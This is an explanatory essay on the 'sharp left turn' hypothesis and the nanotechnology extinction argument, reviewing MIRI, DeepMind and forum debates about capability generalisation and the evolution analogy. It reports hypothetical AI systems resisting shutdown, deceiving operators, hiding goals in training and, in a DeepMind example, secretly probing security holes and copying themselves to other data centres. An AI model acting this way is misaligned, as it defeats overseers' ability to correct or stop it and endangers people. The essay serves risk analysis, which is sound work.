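# The sharp left turn and the nanotechnology route to human extinction by AI

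## What the two arguments claim

The sharp left turn is a hypothesis about how humans could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. On this view, an AI system's abilities will at some point extend to many fields that nobody trained it for, but the good behaviour its developers had got from it until then will not. A second argument is that an AI this capable could quickly kill every human being by inventing microscopic machines that copy themselves. People often debate the two as one argument, but they have separate premises.

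The best-known statements of both arguments come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2022 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which lists roughly forty reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with something like the whole range of human intellectual ability, including science. The self-copying machines appear in the second item. In item 21, Yudkowsky writes that capabilities generalise further than alignment once they start to generalise far. His colleague Nate Soares devoted an essay to that point, *A central AI alignment problem*, and named the idea the "sharp left turn". He posted it on 15 June 2022 on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. MIRI's *July 2022 Newsletter*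 (2022) presented the two pieces together.

### The vocabulary

A system's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, across tasks and fields. A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. A taxi driver who knows every street in the city can get a passenger home fast, but an aligned driver does so instead of taking a detour to run up the fare. Knowing the streets better doesn't make a driver more honest, and it makes a detour easier to disguise.

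The standard for alignment in this debate is very low. Soares follows Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if the chance that it kills more than a billion people is below 50%, and he thinks looking for provable guarantees is silly. So the dispute isn't about whether an AI would share the finer points of anyone's ethics.

Developers train current AI systems with an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a large network until its outputs score well on many examples. Generalisation means that performance or behaviour carries over to situations unlike those examples. A distribution shift is a difference between the training situations and later ones, such as the first icy road for someone who learned to drive in a dry summer. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect of training on documents about alignment appeared close to the training distribution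 and faded further away.

The worrying case for AI is a system that stays competent when conditions differ from those in training but pursues something other than the intended goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from a loss of competence, as when a driver skids on ice. It is more like a learner driver who seemed to know the way to the office but had only ever followed the car in front. On his first day alone, he still drives well but goes to the wrong place.

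Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means. A person who wants to open a bakery and a person who wants to sail round the world may both begin by saving money. For an AI, the shared means would include staying in operation and gaining resources. Members of the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, give an example in *Threat Model Literature Review*. A system ranks its plans by how many paperclips each would produce. Printing gibberish would produce none. Ordering paperclips on the designer's bank account would produce about a million before the designers noticed and switched the system off. In a third plan, the system obeys people while secretly looking for security holes, copies itself into other data centres, makes shutdown impossible, and only then turns to paperclips. This plan would produce by far the most paperclips, so the system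 ranks it first, even though nobody designed it to seek power. The team also raise the objection that a system is less likely to come up with the third plan because it is far more complicated than the others. They answer that many dangerous plans are short.

Corrigibility is willingness to accept correction, modification or shutdown from the people responsible. A corrigible builder stops work when the owner cancels a half-finished extension, even if he thinks it would have looked good. Instrumental convergence works against corrigibility because a system can pursue almost any goal better if it is still running. Yudkowsky's example is fetching coffee, which nobody can do after dying. He adds that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself.

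Soares borrows a puzzle from Yudkowsky that combines capability, direction and corrigibility. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great capability. If the AI produces strawberries rather than something else, its makers have succeeded in directing it. If it then stops, either it is corrigible or it understands unusually well what people mean by doing nothing.

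### What Soares predicts

Soares guesses that some team will one day have an AI that generalises so well, and so far from its training, that it masters "fields like physics, bioengineering, and psychology" and can more or less threaten the world by itself. It probably wouldn't need specific training for its most impressive feats. He expects its alignment to prove shallow at the same time. His main support is an analogy with human evolution: natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but they invented condoms once they were clever enough. He also argues, more theoretically, that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking well, while nothing comparable draws a system towards the goals its makers intended.

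He illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in video games and simulated worlds, and find that the systems readily adopt objectives written in plain English. They train a system to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown. They also train it not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for keeping its side effects small, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. All of this training works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy.

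Only part of the training survives the turn. OpenMind had also trained the system out of a sort of wishful thinking, in which it talked itself into believing that bad situations were unlikely. That lesson survives because accurate beliefs are useful whatever the goal, so greater competence reinforces them. Greater competence does not reinforce the lesson about shutdown, because shutdown interferes with nearly any goal. The system begins to resist shutdown, and deceives its operators if deception is useful. The hypothesis centres on this difference between two lessons that OpenMind had instilled in the same way and with the same apparent success.

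If Soares is right, an AI's good behaviour before the turn is weak evidence about its behaviour after it. He says in advance that he learns little either way from a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions, and he expects scores on alignment tests to improve and create a false sense of security. He admits that this is inconvenient, since people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late. He says he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his view, or if he saw AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them.

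That last answer is thin, though it is right that friendly behaviour today can't settle the matter if both sides expect it. The same point leaves Soares with little support beyond the analogy and the theory. The first weakness listed in the DeepMind team's *Threat Model Literature Review* is that the explicit argument is short and relies heavily on the human case. The review still credits him with identifying a problem upstream of most other accounts of AI catastrophe, or at least level with them, and with making a useful demand of researchers, that any proposed alignment technique should keep working at a high level of capability.

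Soares is gloomy because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hard part of alignment. He does not think the problem is freakishly hard. He compares it to mastering any other scientific field, except that people may have to master it before they have had much time to work with general intelligences. In a follow-up post, he went through a range of current research proposals to explain why he considered the problem neglected.

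### Three claims, the first with two optional additions

Soares's essay runs several predictions together. Two months later Vika, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, pulled them apart. (Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind.) Slightly reworded, the claims are:

- **Claim 1.** Capabilities generalise far. Some AI system performs impressively in many new domains for which nobody optimised or tuned it.
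- **Claim 1a (optional).** Capabilities in the different domains generalise at the same time.
- **Claim 1b (optional).** They do so in a discrete jump instead of continuously.
- **Claim 2.** Alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition.
- **Claim 3.** People can't step in to prevent the transition or to align the system through it.

The argument needs claim 1 because no developer is going to train an AI to disempower humanity, so a system that is good at this must have become good at it by learning other tasks. The optional claims, 1a and 1b, concern how its capabilities improve. With claim 1 alone, an AI might come to excel at chemistry, programming and persuasion one after another over ten years. If 1a is also true, whatever improves one of these skills improves all three, though possibly still slowly. If 1b is true as well, the improvement is sudden. This could happen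 through a capability overhang, in which many half-formed abilities lack the same skill and all become usable once the system acquires it. The word "sharp" in the name seems to refer to 1b, even though Vika and colleagues regard that claim as dispensable.

Claim 2 is the distinctive one, and it is stronger than saying that alignment is difficult. According to Claim 2, the earlier techniques worked on earlier systems but fail on the new one, either because its ability comes from something new or because more of the same ingredients have made it qualitatively more capable. For example, developers might keep a system honest by having experts check its answers. This works as long as the experts can follow the answers. Once they can't, developers need a different kind of method, which someone must already have invented.

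Claim 3 could come true in two ways. People may fail to notice the transition, because it is too quick or because they aren't paying attention, or they may notice it but not make enough progress on alignment in the time they have. A discrete jump would mainly make the first more likely. If the alignment problem is hard enough, the second could happen even if the transition is gradual and people watch it for years.

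A person can drop several of these claims and still expect a catastrophe. Krakovna, who continued to endorse the breakdown, made this point in a later review of it. She compared the sharp left turn with a milder account of the danger that members of DeepMind's safety team had agreed on. In that account, goal misgeneralisation, specification gaming (where the training itself rewards the wrong behaviour), or a mixture of the two leads to an AI that seeks power its designers never meant it to have. This requires claim 1, that capabilities generalise far, and claim 3, that people fail to intervene. It doesn't require claim 2 in full strength, or that the abilities arrive together or in a jump.

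Krakovna thought that some weak form of claim 2 probably has to stay. For a system to deceive its developers, for instance, the tools they use to read its internal workings must fail to detect the deceptive reasoning. But a tool can fail in this way without being fundamentally unsuited to more powerful systems, and she expected most failures to be of this kind. The sharp left turn then becomes a special case of the milder account, with extra conditions that can only make it less probable. Someone who finds discontinuous jumps implausible has a reason to doubt one version of the sharp left turn, but not the milder account. Conversely, an AI that pursues the wrong goal in a new setting supports the milder account without showing that a sharp left turn is coming.

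### Ideas that people confuse with it

A sharp left turn would be a change in what is running inside a network, so a chatbot that is excellent at mathematics but sometimes rude is not an example of one. A reviewer on LessWrong, in *Sharp Left Turn*, complains that people in the field keep reading Soares's essay and taking it to say only that AI has so far become capable faster than it has become well behaved. In the reviewer's picture, a network partway through training is a loose bundle of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goals. Training then pushes the network towards something more coherent and better at reaching goals, because that scores higher, but nothing in that push favours keeping the goals the bundle served. The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem and not understanding it well, so this is an intuition about training rather than a demonstration.

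Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI redesigns itself, the better version redesigns itself again, and so on. Soares says that this is one way to take a sharp left turn, but that he means something broader, an intelligence "general enough to be dangerous". His example is humans, who outstrip every other animal even though they lack the understanding and control of their own minds that self-redesign would require. An argument that self-improvement will run into diminishing returns would therefore rule out only one way the turn could happen.

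A fast economic takeoff, in which AI speeds up growth and invention across society within a few years, is also distinct from the sharp left turn. The sharp left turn concerns a particular system's abilities and alignment, and could happen inside one laboratory before it had any effect on economic statistics. A takeoff can also go wrong without a sharp left turn. DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises such a story by the researcher Andrew Critch. Companies automate management, then engineering, and grow richer by trading with one another. Within a few years hardly any human workers remain, goods are extremely cheap, and nobody can tell whose interests the companies serve. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Competition between them drives the disaster, and the outcome would be much the same whichever firms or AI systems took part.

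One objection to Soares involves both subjects. Some readers say that before a small team has an AI able to kill everyone, a government or another large organization will have a slightly weaker one and will use it to stop any single system from taking control of the future. This assumes that progress spreads fairly evenly. Soares replies that humans did not progress evenly with other animals, since human machines broke sharply from the earlier trend in records for airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity.

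The hardest idea to keep separate from the sharp left turn is deceptive alignment, in which a system already has its own goals during training and behaves well so that its developers won't change it. DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* repeats a comparison by the researcher Evan Hubinger, in which the developer is God and a deceptively aligned model is a man who doesn't care about the Bible but follows its rules to stay out of Hell. OpenMind's system, by contrast, may have no hidden plan while it plays its games. Its deception begins after the turn, when it can understand what it would lose by being shut down. This timing matters to anyone who hopes to catch the problem early. A perfect lie detector used during training would expose a deceptively aligned model, but it might find nothing in OpenMind's system before the turn, because the deception may not have begun.

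### The nanotechnology argument, and how the two fit together

Yudkowsky argues in his second item that a sufficiently capable AI with internet access could design molecular machines that copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air. It could get people to make the first ones unwittingly by ordering proteins from commercial laboratories and persuading someone to mix them. The machines could then spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams undetected, and kill everyone on Earth at the same moment.

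Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of machines by placing molecules precisely. Yudkowsky uses it to illustrate a general claim that a powerful enough mind with even a moderately wide channel to the outside world could gain overwhelming power without depending on human infrastructure. He says he chose this example because there is fairly detailed analysis of what nanotechnology could physically achieve. He also calls it a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work) would find a method at least this good. If chemists showed that the machines can't work, Yudkowsky would need a new example, but this would not refute his general claim.

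If the sharp left turn happens, the world will have a highly capable system that nobody has managed to align. The nanotechnology argument is about what such a system could do to people and how quickly. Either claim could be true without the other. If the left turn happened but self-copying machines were impossible, the system would have to find other means. The DeepMind team, summarising work by the researcher Richard Ngo, mentions new weapons, disinformation, lobbying politicians and making deals with other AIs. One of these might be enough to kill everyone, or people might end up in a long struggle that they could win.

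If nanomachines are possible, an AI might design them even without a sharp left turn. It might be misaligned for a more ordinary reason, such as years of training on badly chosen rewards. Or it might do exactly what its users ask, and they might ask for something dangerous.

The two arguments are connected through claims 1 and 3. Yudkowsky observes that it isn't feasible to train an AI on a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so an AI that succeeds must have generalised from cheaper and safer tasks. The nanotechnology argument therefore needs claim 1, that capabilities generalise far, but it doesn't need a sudden jump or the failure of techniques that once worked. A reader who doubts that abilities will ever generalise so far has grounds to doubt both arguments. Nanotechnology also bears on claim 3, because a weapon that kills everyone at once leaves nobody to repair a system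 that has turned out badly. A reader who thinks such machines are impossible has some reason to expect more time for repair, and so to be less sure of claim 3.

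## The comparison with human evolution

Soares and Yudkowsky support the idea of a sharp left turn by comparing it to human evolution. They draw two inferences from this comparison, one about capabilities and one about goals.

The inference about capabilities is that an AI's abilities might break from their trend, as those of humans did. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection gradually made animals better at finding food and avoiding predators. Then a single species went from stone tools to Moon landings in too short a time for its brain to change much further. As Soares points out, this didn't require many generations of selection for skill at rocket engineering.

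Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which means success in passing on one's genes, either directly or through relatives, as when a childless woman helps raise her sister's children. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings both habits spread their genes. People can now reason about genes, which their ancestors couldn't, yet they use contraception instead of deliberately pursuing fitness. The inference about goals is that an AI might likewise behave as its developers intend only while its situation resembles its training.

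A reader can accept either inference without the other. A species could suddenly become powerful and use all its power to have descendants, or it could lose interest in reproduction without ever learning much. The inference about capabilities supports claim 1, that abilities generalise far, and perhaps the optional claim that they jump. The inference about goals supports claim 2, that alignment fails along the way.

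Yudkowsky also says that people were still serving their genes when they took up farming, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and stopped only after a late burst of technology. This delay fits Soares's warning about good behaviour before the turn. But Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, notes that condom-like devices go back at least 5,000 years and that many tribal peoples knew of contraceptive herbs. People knew about contraception long before birth rates collapsed, which makes the human case look less sudden than Yudkowsky suggests.

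### Why human abilities broke from the trend

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the human break had a specific cause that is absent from AI training. His essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

Pope begins by arguing that when an animal dies, nearly everything its brain learned is lost, and the next generation starts again. Only the genes carry over, and selection changes the mix of genes slightly. Pope roughly estimates that if a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts twenty years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time that selection makes one.

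Culture let people pass on some of this learning. Pope calculates that even if only one part in ten thousand of it reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He thinks human brains had been improving smoothly, and that progress suddenly sped up when people could build on what their parents knew.

AI developers put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the resulting network. They don't run a billion steps of learning and throw away the result before making one small change to the design, so they have no comparable wasted learning to recover. Pope does mention a method that trains on two levels, with 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner one, but later researchers removed almost all the inner computation and got about the same performance.

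Pope concludes that anyone who understands what caused the human break, and sees that AI development lacks that cause, should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI. He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other car makers can learn nothing about their own designs.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that hardly any comparison with history could meet this standard. He imagines a past in which civilisation took millions of years of steady progress and people consciously worked to spread their genes. That past would have reassured people about AI, so the actual one should worry them at least a little. Mowshowitz is right about the logic, but an event can lose almost all its value as evidence once its cause is known. For example, burst pipes in one house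 should worry the neighbours, but hardly at all once they learn that the owner turned off the heating in January.

Mowshowitz's stronger objection concerns the exceptions Pope allows. Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own new training data. Mowshowitz likens these to people working out how to teach other people, and to parents preparing lessons for their children. Both are forms of culture, which Pope holds responsible for the sudden jump in human capabilities.

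Pope expects a smaller jump from these sources than culture gave humans, with time for experiments along the way. Mowshowitz questions this, arguing that many copies of a human-level AI researcher, all working at machine speed, could surely accelerate the field by orders of magnitude. He pictures AI reaching vast superintelligence within a few years, after an information age that lasted decades and an industrial age that lasted centuries, and remarks, "That seems like a sharp enough left turn to me." Perhaps he is right, but his argument is about what automated researchers could do and doesn't depend on the comparison with human evolution.

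Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, disputes Pope's claim that animals before humans had no way to pass on what they learned. Many animals teach their young, or their young imitate them, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey does something and when it watches another do the same thing. Kulveit cites experiments that found mirror neurons made up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain. If monkeys already had so much machinery for copying their parents, and copying were enough to cause a rapid gain in abilities, it's odd that no species before humans had one.

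Kulveit proposes instead that culture became a second kind of evolution. Once each idea spread, on average, to more than one new brain, ideas could multiply and compete as genes do, only faster. He also imagines a fantasy world in which an ape can cast a useful spell by repeating one exact string of 128 bits. The apes can easily pass on 128 bits, but they don't have the right ones. When one stumbles on the string, its descendants leap ahead, even though no bottleneck in transmission has disappeared.

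One commenter replied that without symbolic language, none of the channels animals use to pass on information could carry much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit thought this helped his case, because language is the sort of invention that might appear suddenly. Modern humans are unusually good at absorbing knowledge from their elders, but this doesn't show that the ability first set our ancestors apart. It may have evolved after culture began, through some ten thousand generations of selection. Similarly, chihuahuas are far more docile than wolves, but nobody infers that docility first set their ancestors apart.

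Other accounts of human origins include causes that neither man emphasises. Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution* describes a theory in which climate swings and tools worked together. In this theory, tools let early humans move into new places. Periods of harsh climate then split them into small groups, where new genes and customs took hold faster than in large ones.

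Kulveit thinks the human record is too obscure for anyone to predict a jump in AI from it or to rule one out, and this seems the fairest verdict on the exchange. Pope has described one way the human break could have happened without any sudden improvement in intelligence, so a jump in AI can't be inferred from the human record alone. But he hasn't shown that it did happen that way, which he would need to do before dismissing the record entirely. Neither critic refutes the more limited point that a general learner can go very far beyond its starting point with the brain it already has.

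### Whether people stopped serving their genes

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022) makes the modest claim that people don't literally try to maximise their genetic fitness, and often give some of it up for other things. It distinguishes this from the disputed claim that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

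He supports the modest claim with thought experiments. In one, a surgeon offers to replace a man's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that calculates its useful effects, such as leading him to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If the man fears that women will find him dull, the surgeon will make him just enough more attractive to compensate. A fitness maximiser would accept. It would also gladly die if a creature made from its atoms would then spread its genes as efficiently as possible. Most people would refuse both offers.

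People's everyday behaviour also suggests that they aren't trying to have as many offspring as possible. *A lot of people want kids*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, observes that people compete much harder for places at elite universities than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants didn't try to have thousands of children, although they could have.

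People love their children, and many badly want to have some. Soares replies that parents would still love a child who somehow exchanged its genes for silicon. Loving children and spreading genes went together on the savannah, but technology can separate them.

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, thinks that the comparison starts from a false premise. In the comparison, evolution optimised humans for fitness but humans didn't end up pursuing it, so an AI trained for some goal may not pursue that goal either. Sotala regards the claim that evolution optimised humans for fitness as a technically incorrect shorthand. *Concepts of fitness and selection*, a paper on evolutionary theory, takes a similar view. It examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each of them fitness measures the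 intensity of selection. That is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

If fitness is only a measure, selection must act on particular traits, and the favoured traits change with the surroundings. In Sotala's example, selection favours bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote in some conditions, and bacteria that make neither in others. He contrasts this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its developers rewarded it for winning, and never for losing, throughout its training. Humans were never trained towards one goal in that way. They have always had a mixture of drives, from wanting children to wanting to make art, so they had no single target to abandon. Developers, however, can train an AI for one explicit goal from the start, and Sotala expects this to work much more reliably.

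A critic in the discussion below the essay answered that the two descriptions of selection are compatible. Animals that move between cold and warm places face selection for long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat, which together amount to selection for a rule about when to grow each. Fitness could in principle be written as a huge list of such rules, but no animal carries the whole list because its genes and brain have limited room. Training an AI has limits too, and may produce whatever simple goal happens to fit the training examples. Yudkowsky similarly says that even hard training on one exact measure of success doesn't make that measure the AI's goal.

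Another critic agreed that people have kept their old drives but argued that their behaviour has changed. Blinking is a fixed response, but curiosity and the fear of death leave people to reason about what to do, so these drives can produce entirely new behaviour when circumstances change. For nearly all of history, nobody could have set out to eradicate a disease. Then people, acting on the same drives they had always had, eradicated smallpox in almost no time by evolutionary standards.

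Sotala replied that the ancients would have understood perfectly well, and would have cheered if told of magicians who had destroyed a disease for ever. We can still follow the motives of Homer's characters. He therefore accepts a weak version of the argument, that behaviour may drift by some unknown amount in new conditions, but rejects a strong version, that history shows an AI's behaviour would change catastrophically by default.

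This is a good defence of human continuity, but Sotala is judging it as a human, while AI developers will be judging an AI from the outside. An AI could recognise all its old drives in its new behaviour and feel no break with its past, while the people who built it were horrified by what it was doing. For the developers, the weak version is bad enough if the unknown amount turns out to be large.

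*Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by dynomight, distinguishes how well evolution instilled goals in humans from how well it chose those goals, which helps to explain why both sides find so much support. People buy grapefruit because they are hungry, not to have more descendants. Evolution broke fitness into smaller goals like this and instilled them very successfully. Hunger and lust are as strong as ever, which is what impresses Sotala. Evolution did less well at choosing the goals, because lust stopped leading reliably to children once people could have sex without conceiving. Developers can fail in the same way. They might train an AI to win its users' approval, succeed completely, and discover later that what wins approval no longer reliably benefits users.

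### Humanity as a success

Cannell thinks the comparison should focus on results, not motives. If evolution's goal is something like the number of copies of a species' genes, then humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. In his view, humans stayed aligned with that goal through the kind of sudden rise in intelligence that worries people about AI. This alignment didn't depend on any one motive. When one mechanism fails in some people, others remain, and a few people consciously try to have as many descendants as they can. If everyone else stopped having children, the genes of those few would take over.

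Cannell also looks for species that became too clever to reproduce and finds none. If this tended to happen, there might be ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants. He admits that people would not be here if their own ancestors had failed in this way, but he thinks they could still have found traces of other species that did.

The commenter TekhneMakre objected that Cannell was counting the wrong thing, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose gene A gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but each copy slightly reduces the offspring of the whole species. Gene B does the opposite, slightly reducing its carriers' offspring and slightly increasing the species'. A will spread until every animal has it, even if the species then dies out, and B will vanish. By this standard, people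 who could have large families but choose not to are clearly failing.

Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups and that his argument doesn't depend on the exact definition. He argued that the failure people fear from AI is extinction, a score of zero, and humans haven't scored zero on any reasonable measure of evolutionary success. TekhneMakre thought this was like searching for one thing, getting an extreme result of another kind, and claiming that had been the goal all along, which would mean no search could ever fail.

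Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, suggests a still wider measure, on which natural selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including durable rocks and memorable ideas. Humans may do superbly at existing. They might spread to other galaxies, helped by urges that were useful 200,000 years ago and that one might have expected to misfire by now. Grace doesn't claim that people try as hard as they could to survive, and she sees a large chance that they will destroy themselves.

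Instrumental convergence seems to provide a decisive reply to Grace, since people would want to survive and expand with almost any goals. An AI that spread across the galaxy would also do very well at existing, but that would not help the people it had displaced. Cannell's headcount has a milder form of the same weakness, since people need food, safety and company for many reasons besides having descendants. Developers need to know whether an AI keeps the goals that it would not have picked up anyway.

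Soares agrees that natural selection can't want anything, which some people take to mean that humans never had a real target. But he expects an AI to look at humanity in much the same way, and to decide that human wishes are too incoherent to count as clear goals.

### A designer called Ev

Pope separately objects to the inference about goals. He argues that each person is born without habits and learns from the world around them, so ancient and modern people are like two systems trained on different data, and we should expect them to behave differently. No one person was trained in prehistoric Africa and then moved to a city full of ice-cream shops. Mowshowitz doesn't find this reassuring, because if everything depends on the details of each round of learning, developers who keep changing their methods and data have reason to be nervous.

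In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on AI safety and neuroscience, tries to repair the comparison. He agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it. He replaces evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. Ev wants each person to behave in roughly the way that best spreads that person's genes, given what everyone else is doing.

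Ev gives her humans a brain that learns throughout life and chooses its innate drives. She adds pain so that they will avoid injury, and a liking for sweet things, stronger when they are hungry, so that they will eat nourishing food. She tests groups of them in Africa and adjusts the design until they behave as she hopes. Then she leaves them alone until 2025. Their brains are the same when she returns, because in the story the interval is too short for further evolution to matter.

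Ev stands for the programmers who will build an AGI. A human lifetime of learning stands for the AI's training, and the 100,000 years stand for a period in which AI systems work things out for themselves without close human approval.

Ev returns to many surprises. Some people care intensely about the position of Jupiter in the sky. Others dislike the drives she gave them and take drugs to suppress their hunger. She gave people a taste for novelty so that they would explore the land around them, and they use it to explore imaginary landscapes in video games while sitting indoors. According to Byrnes, many human inventions satisfy the innate drives more directly than anything in Ev's Africa could.

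While natural selection was shaping humans, nobody wanted to spread their genes, because nobody knew what genes were. Other drives produced behaviour that spread them anyway. The missing goal began to matter when people became able to remake their surroundings. Byrnes argues that a goal missing from an AI may likewise go unnoticed in testing and become important only later, through changes the AI itself has made.

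The new story avoids several objections. Ev has a purpose, so Sotala can't object that there was never a target. She shapes a learner and its rewards much as a programmer does, and the story doesn't involve generations of slightly different genes. Byrnes also denies that the human break was a one-off effect of starting to pass on knowledge. He says Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years. He faults Pope for counting only how fast ideas travel and leaving out people's ability to pick the good ones and build on them.

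This repair works only if future AI systems keep learning by themselves the way human societies do. Byrnes says that the AI models publicly available when he wrote did not do so to any significant degree, and that newer models were better because people supplied new data and training methods. He predicts that this will change, probably more gradually than in a single training run, though he fears that developers will waste the couple of years they might have. A reader who doubts this prediction will learn little about AI from the story of Ev.

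It doesn't settle the dispute with Cannell and Grace either. Modern humans have few children, but there are billions of them, so it is unclear whether Ev would be pleased. Byrnes replies that Ev is an invention, so readers can give her whatever deeper purpose they like. If people one day replaced their DNA with some better molecule, one version of Ev would be content and another would be appalled, though both could have designed the same humans. Byrnes insists only that Ev would be surprised. That is a much weaker conclusion than the one Soares draws from evolution, because a surprise can be harmless.

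A commenter pointed out that Ev's instructions were crude, limited to a few tastes and aversions, while developers train language models on philosophy, court judgments and millions of stories about what people want. Byrnes hopes that developers will do better than Ev. But he worries that a system which understands human wishes very well may still not stay motivated by them, and he thinks the good behaviour of today's models can't show whether it will.

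The biggest difference is that Ev went away, whereas developers can examine a system before they release it and check and correct its work afterwards. Byrnes calls this an important point, but he doubts that tests before release can give much confidence, since he has watched human beings all his life and still has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. He gives more weight to supervising a system while it runs, because people who understood each new discovery could tell the AI what they thought of it before it went further. But an AI that runs a company is useful because it can deal with problems nobody foresaw, and its owners will be tempted to let it work without supervision.

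Mowshowitz adds that natural selection never entirely stopped constraining human behavior. It acted on cultures as well as on bodies. For example, religious communities that forbade their members to have children stayed small. This restrained people fairly well while cultures changed slowly, but less well once cultures began to change within a lifetime. Human supervisors are vastly faster and more perceptive than natural selection, but whether they would be fast enough depends on the speed of the AI they are watching, and human history doesn't show how fast that would be.

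### What a single case can support

Kulveit observes that natural selection kept the brains of every other species more or less aligned with genetic fitness. Counting all animal species would therefore make failure look extremely rare. But the count provides little evidence about minds that can reason about genes or invent contraceptives, because humans are the only example.

Human evolution is also not a random example. Only a species that had become unusually capable and hadn't yet died out could hold this debate. People were therefore bound to find a dramatic rise in ability in their own past, whether such rises are common or rare, and to find that their ancestors had survived it. This makes the human record poor evidence of how often intelligence arrives in a jump, and Cannell's appeal to human success has the same problem.

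Human evolution is only one case, but it shows that a process that rewards useful behaviour can produce a capable mind that doesn't share the aim behind the reward, and that the difference may stay hidden until the mind gains new options. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. But Soares needs evidence from AI itself to show that a sharp left turn is likely. In practice, the comparison suggests what to look for. For example, developers who have trained a system to be honest would want to know whether it values honesty or something that honesty brought it during training.

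## Whether capability could jump across many domains at once

Human history can't show whether an AI's abilities will jump, so researchers have looked for signs in AI systems themselves. They ask whether abilities generalise far, whether they rise together, and whether they rise suddenly. One good result in a field that nobody trained a system for is some evidence that its abilities generalise. To find out whether abilities rise together, researchers have to test the same systems in many fields. They also have to test often to find out whether the rise is sudden, because a gain that appears between two tests a year apart could have taken a day or the whole year.

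### Learning outside training

A system that kept learning after its developers had finished training it could gain abilities they hadn't planned for. The simplest way for it to keep learning is to take notes. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take in only a limited amount of text at a time (its context window) and loses whatever falls outside it. With a notebook, it can use on Tuesday what it worked out on Monday. The network stays the same, but the notes may eventually let it do things that no test with an empty notebook would have revealed. Taking the notebook away may not help, because a system that can post text on public websites and read it later can keep its notes there.

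A mild version of this is already on the market. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described an experimental feature of its programming tool, Codex, that lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. Older models summarized a long session whenever the window filled up, and the summary could leave out why an attempted repair had failed.

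A system might also get more out of the same computing power. If someone showed it a good way to reason step by step about a subject, it might do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's worth. Or it might split a job among helpers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that an engineer asked its Fable 5.2 model for a prototype operating system. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model started from an empty folder and directed more than 1,000 helper agents for eight days, and the resulting system booted on a laptop.

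Notes and helpers make a system more capable, but not necessarily at everything. Notes about plumbing, for example, don't help with chemistry.

### One general method, or one missing skill

Another proposed mechanism would improve capability in many subjects at once. A network may begin with separate tricks for adding numbers, translating French and playing chess openings. Because training favours whatever scores well, it might at some point replace these tricks with a single general method for learning new tasks.

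Language models already do something like this on a small scale. Given two or three worked examples of an unfamiliar task, a model can often do the next one without any change to its network. This is evidence of some general learning ability, but it doesn't show that the ability arrived all at once. A general method could spread through a network slowly, replacing the old tricks one by one.

A capability overhang would more naturally produce a rise that is both broad and sudden. It would be like a restaurant that has excellent cooks and a full larder but no gas. Once someone connects the gas, the restaurant can serve every dish on the menu that evening, even though the cooks have not improved since the morning.

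For an AI, the missing skill could be situational awareness, which means understanding that it is an AI and how people train and use it. A system might know a great deal about computers, companies and human psychology without having applied any of it to its own situation. Once it did, it could use all that knowledge in its plans. A system might also find a better way to learn from low-quality data, which would make a large amount of half-useful material valuable at once.

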